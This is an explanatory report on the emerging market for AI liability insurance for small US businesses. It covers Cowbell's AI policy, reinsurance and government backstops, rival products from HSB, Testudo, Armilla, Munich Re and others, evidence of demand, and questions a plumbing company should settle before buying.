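Reinsurance can pay for much of a large event. Suppose the insurer pays the first $10 million of any event and its reinsurers pay the next $90 million. In the $180 million example, the insurer would still owe $90 million, made up of the first $10 million and the $80 million above the reinsurers' limit. The two companies that first issued Cowbell's Prime 250 cyber policy expected to pass most of the risk to reinsurers, according to The Insurer's *Cowbell Cyber launches $15mn limits program with Obsidian and Benchmark*.

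CSIS doubts that reinsurance can work in the usual way for AI, because a pool of businesses that share a model behaves like "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". That is true of a pool that contains only AI policies, but reinsurers also cover earthquakes, storms and shipwrecks, which don't become more likely when a model fails, and a large reinsurer could manage a $180 million loss. The greater danger is that the same reinsurer also backs hundreds of cyber, professional and general liability policies that cover AI without mentioning it, and one fault could produce claims under all of them. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon making a similar point, that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

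Cowbell has not disclosed any of these defenses for its AI policy. The reports by Insurance Journal and Bacudo mention no aggregate limit, exclusion for widespread events, cap on how many customers share a model provider, or reinsurance agreement. The policy may well have some of them, since an insurer would be taking a serious risk without any. Their strength matters to customers because guaranty funds usually don't cover non-admitted policies if the insurer fails.

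### Should the government pay for the worst losses?

Some researchers want the government to cover losses too large for insurers. It already does this for nuclear accidents, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and for terrorism, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI modeled on the nuclear one. Private companies would bear the first layer of losses, the industry would jointly fund a second, and the government would pay only above that. CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million in the first layer and tens of billions of dollars in the second. The law would have to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. CSIS warns that without those definitions, the courts could spend years settling what qualifies, as they did in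 the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya attack.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about insuring AI is exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS is too optimistic in replying that, if they are right, the backstop would never be used and "would cost nothing". An insurer that expects the government to pay for the worst events has less reason to avoid them, even in years when none occurs. CSIS itself cites a warning from Trout and colleagues that the terrorism program works as a subsidy and has encouraged insurers to take less care.

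Leung and colleagues compare six ways of handling failures at model providers. They expect catastrophe bonds to come second to last and a government backstop last, because no AI disaster has yet created the political pressure for a backstop. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money if a specified event happens, and the insurer keeps that money to pay claims. For AI, nobody has agreed on what the event should be. A bond that paid out after a six-hour outage would provide nothing if a model stayed online and gave wrong answers.

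None of this is likely to make much difference to a policy for small businesses. The hypothetical $180 million event would be a disaster for Cowbell's program, but it wouldn't exceed the first layer of the backstop that CSIS describes. Trout and colleagues consider much larger events, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and PYMNTS reports their estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. If a bad update made 3,000 agents overpay their suppliers, the plumbing company would depend on its own insurer's capital and reinsurance.

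## What else can a small business buy, and will it buy?

The closest alternative to Cowbell's policy for a firm the size of the plumbing company is AI liability cover from HSB, a specialty insurer in the Munich Re group. HSB's policy pays only for claims that other people bring, so the company would get nothing back if its agent paid a fraudster. Most other AI policies are for large companies or for companies that sell AI.

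### What small firms can buy

In 2026, HSB introduced insurance for small and medium-sized companies that covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury resulting from a business's use of AI. CG 40 47 removes the same three kinds of claim from a commercial general liability (CGL) policy, and HSB's product page presents its cover as filling that gap. In one of HSB's examples, an employee of an appliance retailer uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the dishwasher then leaks and causes extensive water damage.

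HSB offers this cover only through other insurers, which add it to their own business policies, so the plumbing company can get it only if its insurer works with HSB. The product still needed regulators' approval when HSB announced it, but Jones's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* lists it as available in all US states.

Insurance that regulators have to approve is normally admitted. HSB's cover therefore seems to contradict Rosanes's claim that in August 2026 no admitted product replaced the AI cover that CGL policies were losing. Perhaps few insurers had begun to offer HSB's cover by then. HSB's product page doesn't name any that do.

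HSB's limit may be low. Jones reports that HSB's partners have full authority to approve limits of up to $100,000. Higher limits may be possible, but if the plumbing company has $100,000 of cover and the burned customer wins $400,000 (an invented figure), the company owes $300,000. According to Insurance Business' *AI liability emerges as “the new cyber” for SMEs*, an HSB executive considers the frequency of AI losses highly uncertain, which gives HSB reason to be careful.

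A small firm could also apply to Testudo, which sells generative AI liability insurance backed by Lloyd's of London. Founder Shield, a broker that sells the policy, describes it on its page *Generative AI Liability Insurance* as cover for US businesses with revenue of up to $10 billion that use generative AI but don't sell it. The page gives no minimum size. Atrium, one of the insurers behind the policy, puts the highest limit at $9.25 million per customer. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that the company can give a price within an hour, based on the customer's AI provider, how the customer uses the AI, and general facts about the business.

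Testudo's policy covers claims for purely financial loss, which are not on Cowbell's published list. Founder Shield's example of such a claim involves an airline whose chatbot invents a refund policy, much like the Moffatt case. Testudo's policy doesn't cover the insured business's own losses. It is also claims-made, and the business must report the claim while the policy is in force.

Legal costs count toward Testudo's limit too, so if the limit is $500,000, a lawsuit that costs $150,000 to defend leaves $350,000 for damages. A standard CGL policy pays for lawyers on top of the limit.

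### Policies for larger companies and AI vendors

Armilla AI (2026) sells a separate AI liability policy with limits of up to $25 million. It covers claims over an agent's wrong decisions and misuse of its tools, as well as other people's financial losses from inaccurate output. Armilla's customers range from growing AI companies to some of the largest US corporations. Each policy includes an independent certification of the customer's AI system, which alone probably costs more than an eight-person firm would want to pay for the whole policy.

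The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures companies that sell AI agents against losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The agents must be tested before the company is insured. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, put them through 5,835 tests to earn the certification its policy is based on.

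A vendor's liability insurer normally pays only what the vendor owes, so buying an agent from an insured vendor may protect the plumbing company less than it expects. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $3,000, the insurer would normally pay no more than that towards the $80,000 of useless pipework.

Munich Re's aiSure could help a small customer more, because vendors can use it to back promises about how well their AI performs. Under the warranties Munich Re describes, a vendor compensates its clients for financial losses from AI errors. Munich Re also insures companies that use AI on a large scale, including for lost revenue and legal damages. One version, sold with the insurer Mosaic, covers up to €15 million and pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

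An accuracy target may still leave a small customer with a large loss. Suppose the plumbing company's agent reads 480 bills a year and the vendor guarantees 99 percent accuracy. The agent can misread four bills and still meet the target, even if one of those mistakes turns a $1,800 payment into $18,000.

Corgi sells AI cover as an addition to technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies. Artificial Lawyer's *Corgi Launches AI Liability Insurance* (2026) describes modules such as algorithmic bias and data poisoning, each with its own limit and retention. Customers are covered only for the modules they choose. Corgi's sales page, *Insurance for AI, Built for Model Risk*, is aimed at AI companies. A plumbing company is unlikely to have a technology E&O policy to add the modules to.

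Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, announced $10 million of funding in October 2026. It plans to use software to monitor every agent a company runs and block bad decisions, and to insure the risk that remains, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would have a strong reason to make its software work, since it would pay for mistakes the software missed. Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents* describes the product as one for large companies.

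Klaimee, another San Francisco start-up, also certifies and insures AI agents. According to Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*, Klaimee's cover starts when an agent acts on its own. Cowbell promotes its policy in a similar way.

| Policy | Intended buyer | Trigger | Own losses or claims by others | Highest limit | On sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell AI Liability | Small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents | An AI Incident | Both | Not published | From 1 January 2027 |
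| Cowbell Prime One | Companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Cyber incidents, including misuse of AI systems | Both | $10 million | Since April 2026 |
| HSB AI Liability | Small and medium-sized businesses that use AI | Injury, property damage or advertising claims involving AI | Claims by others | $100,000, possibly more | Yes, through partner insurers |
| Testudo | US businesses that use generative AI | Harm from AI output | Claims by others | $9.25 million | Yes |
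| Armilla | Mid-sized and large companies | Errors by AI models and agents | Mainly claims by others | $25 million | Since April 2025 |
| AIUC | Companies that sell AI agents | Agent failures, after certification | Mainly claims by others | $50 million | Yes |
| Munich Re aiSure | AI vendors and large users of AI | AI performance errors | Both | €15 million through Mosaic | Yes |
| Corgi AI endorsement | Mainly technology companies | Depends on the module | Mainly claims by others | Set for each module | Yes |
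| Harbor | Large companies | Agent mistakes that its software doesn't block | Unclear | Unclear | Announced in October 2026 |

Several sellers claim to have been first. Armilla AI's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* describes the company's April 2025 policy as the first affirmative AI liability insurance, meaning the first to cover AI explicitly. ElevenLabs calls its policy "first-of-its-kind". Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, so these claims depend on how narrowly each company defines its product. Cowbell's policy is the only one in the table that offers small firms cover for their own losses, which matters more to them than which policy came first.

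### A separate policy or added wording?

An insurer can cover AI in a standalone policy, as Cowbell does, or add wording to a policy the customer already has, as HSB and Corgi do. CFC has put AI wording into its existing policies. Fenwick compares AI to cyber risk, where insurers introduced exclusions first and then sold endorsements and standalone policies. With AI, these steps have overlapped, since Armilla's standalone policy went on sale nine months before the ISO exclusions took effect.

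A separate policy can have a trigger that fits AI, while wording added to an existing policy has to work with definitions that insurers wrote for other risks. For example, Prime One expressly covers AI-related incidents, but the incidents Cowbell names in its announcement involve unauthorized access to AI systems or unauthorized use of them. An agent can misread a bill without any unauthorized access or use.

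If Chubb is right that most AI losses are familiar claims, a separate policy may repeat cover the buyer already has. For example, if the plumbing company's CGL policy has no AI exclusion, Cowbell's injury cover largely duplicates it. The company would pay for both policies but could collect only once for the same burn.

A separate AI policy has its own limit. Suppose the company has a $1 million cyber policy with AI wording, and a ransomware attack in March uses $800,000 of the annual limit. If the company's AI agent leaks the customer list in September, only $200,000 is left to cover it. With a separate AI policy, the company could have another $1 million available.

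But separate policies also have separate retentions. If a manipulated agent causes $50,000 of costs under the cyber policy and $40,000 under the AI policy, and each has a $10,000 retention, the company bears $20,000, compared with $10,000 under a single policy with the same retention.

Disputes between insurers are the main drawback of buying separately. Chubb's *Key questions to ask your insurance broker* (2026) reports that AI incidents are already leading to claims under several policies at once and arguments over what those policies mean. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* describes a joint arrangement in which Armilla and the insurer Chaucer try to avoid such arguments by agreeing beforehand how to divide losses. Chaucer covers data breaches, outages and failed technology services, while Armilla covers mistakes by AI models and agents where no cyber event has occurred.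 Each policy has its own limit.

That arrangement is for large companies, since its AI limits are $25 million or more. Cowbell could write a similar rule for small businesses, and this would be easier if Chaucer, which already issues Prime One, also issued the AI policy.

An endorsement that adds AI coverage to an existing policy is likely to be cheaper than a separate policy. In a made-up example, an insurer expects AI injury claims to cost $200 a year per customer. Selling and managing a separate policy takes $600 of work by the insurer and two brokers, while adding an endorsement takes $50. The separate policy would have to cost at least $800, but the endorsement could cost $250. An insurer that adds the endorsement to every customer's policy also avoids attracting mainly the riskiest customers.

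If the agent only answers questions and drafts text, and the plumbing company's CGL policy excludes AI, cover like HSB's is probably the better value, provided the limit is high enough. Once the agent can send money, the company needs cover for its own losses. It could ask its crime insurer to treat payments by the agent like payments by an employee, but that would help only if someone had deceived the agent. Cowbell's policy might cover more.

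### Will small firms buy AI cover?

The best-known evidence of demand is a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, published in October 2025, in which over 90 percent wanted insurance for generative AI. Armilla AI cites the survey on a page promoting its policy to AI vendors.

The survey provides little evidence about small US firms. A corporate insurance buyer arranges insurance as part of the job, while the owner of a plumbing company may think about it once a year, when the broker calls. Owners who want cover also may not buy it. For example, 90 out of 100 owners might say they would like AI insurance, but only five might buy it at $2,000 a year with a $10,000 retention.

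HSB surveyed 1,000 smaller businesses, with one to 500 employees, and found that 74 percent used AI. In its announcement, HSB also reported that 91 percent plan to use AI in the future, but on its product page it makes the stronger claim that 91 percent plan to expand their use. HSB sells AI insurance, so it benefits if AI use looks widespread.

In autumn 2025, far fewer firms, only about one in ten, reported using AI in the US Census Bureau's business survey. The Bureau asked about AI used to produce goods or services, which would leave out a plumber who uses a chatbot to write advertisements. In HSB's survey, marketing was the most common use, at 47 percent. AI use has probably grown since the Census figure, but the results also differ because the two surveys counted different things.

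Neither figure shows how many small firms use AI agents. A business that asks ChatGPT for a slogan counts as an AI user, just like one whose agent pays its suppliers, but only the second has much use for Cowbell's cover for misdirected payments. HSB found that 43 percent used AI in operations, which could mean agents or a program that forecasts next month's sales.

Insurers have sold cyber insurance for more than 20 years, and many small US firms still don't have it, so demand for AI cover may also grow slowly. A plumbing company with no cyber policy would have good reason to buy one before AI cover, because ransomware and data theft are better-documented threats than harm caused by AI agents.

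The chief executive of CRC Specialty, a US wholesale broker, thinks AI cover may not sell until there are real losses. This is plausible, but the losses would have to be large and public. Most agent mistakes that owners see, such as a boiler quote $900 too low, cost less than a typical retention. An owner who learns that the policy wouldn't have paid for any of last year's mistakes may be less willing to buy it. Larger losses at small firms rarely become public.

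Contracts could create demand sooner. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant insurance. Armilla, which profits from such requirements, says large corporations have begun to require AI insurance from their AI vendors. These requirements don't yet seem to affect plumbers, but a property manager who already asks a plumbing company for proof of CGL insurance could start asking whether the policy excludes AI.

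If that happens, the plumbing company will probably buy the cheapest coverage that satisfies the property manager. The manager cares about a flooded building, not about money the company's AI agent sent to the wrong account. Contract requirements could therefore help HSB more than Cowbell.

### Questions to settle before buying

Armilla advises buyers to send their questions to a broker in writing. This is good advice, but the policy's wording normally overrides what a broker says about it, so a written answer from the insurer is worth more. The plumbing company should settle these questions before it buys Cowbell's policy or a similar one:

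- Do its current policies, above all the CGL policy, exclude AI?
- What can the agent do without a person's approval, and has the company written that down? If the agent can't spend money, the company has little need for cover for misdirected payments.
- Would the policy pay if the agent misread a bill, or if an employee approved the mistake? Cowbell's three named causes of direct transaction loss may not include either.
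- Does the policy pay to rebuild deleted records and replace lost income? None of the items Cowbell has named clearly does.
- Does it cover claims from customers who lost only money, or whose private data leaked? Cowbell's list of claims leaves out both.
- How does the policy determine whether AI caused a loss? Armilla warns that without a definition, the insurer may decide this after the company has made a claim.
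- What are the sublimit and retention for each kind of loss, and do legal costs reduce the limit?
- Does the policy pay less if the same fault affects many businesses?
- Which controls must the company keep in place, and does its application describe them accurately?
- If the cyber policy also covers the loss, which insurer pays first?
- If the policy is claims-made, how long must the company keep renewing it to stay covered for earlier mistakes?
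- Which insurance company issues the policy, and what is its financial rating? A non-admitted policy usually has no guaranty fund behind it.
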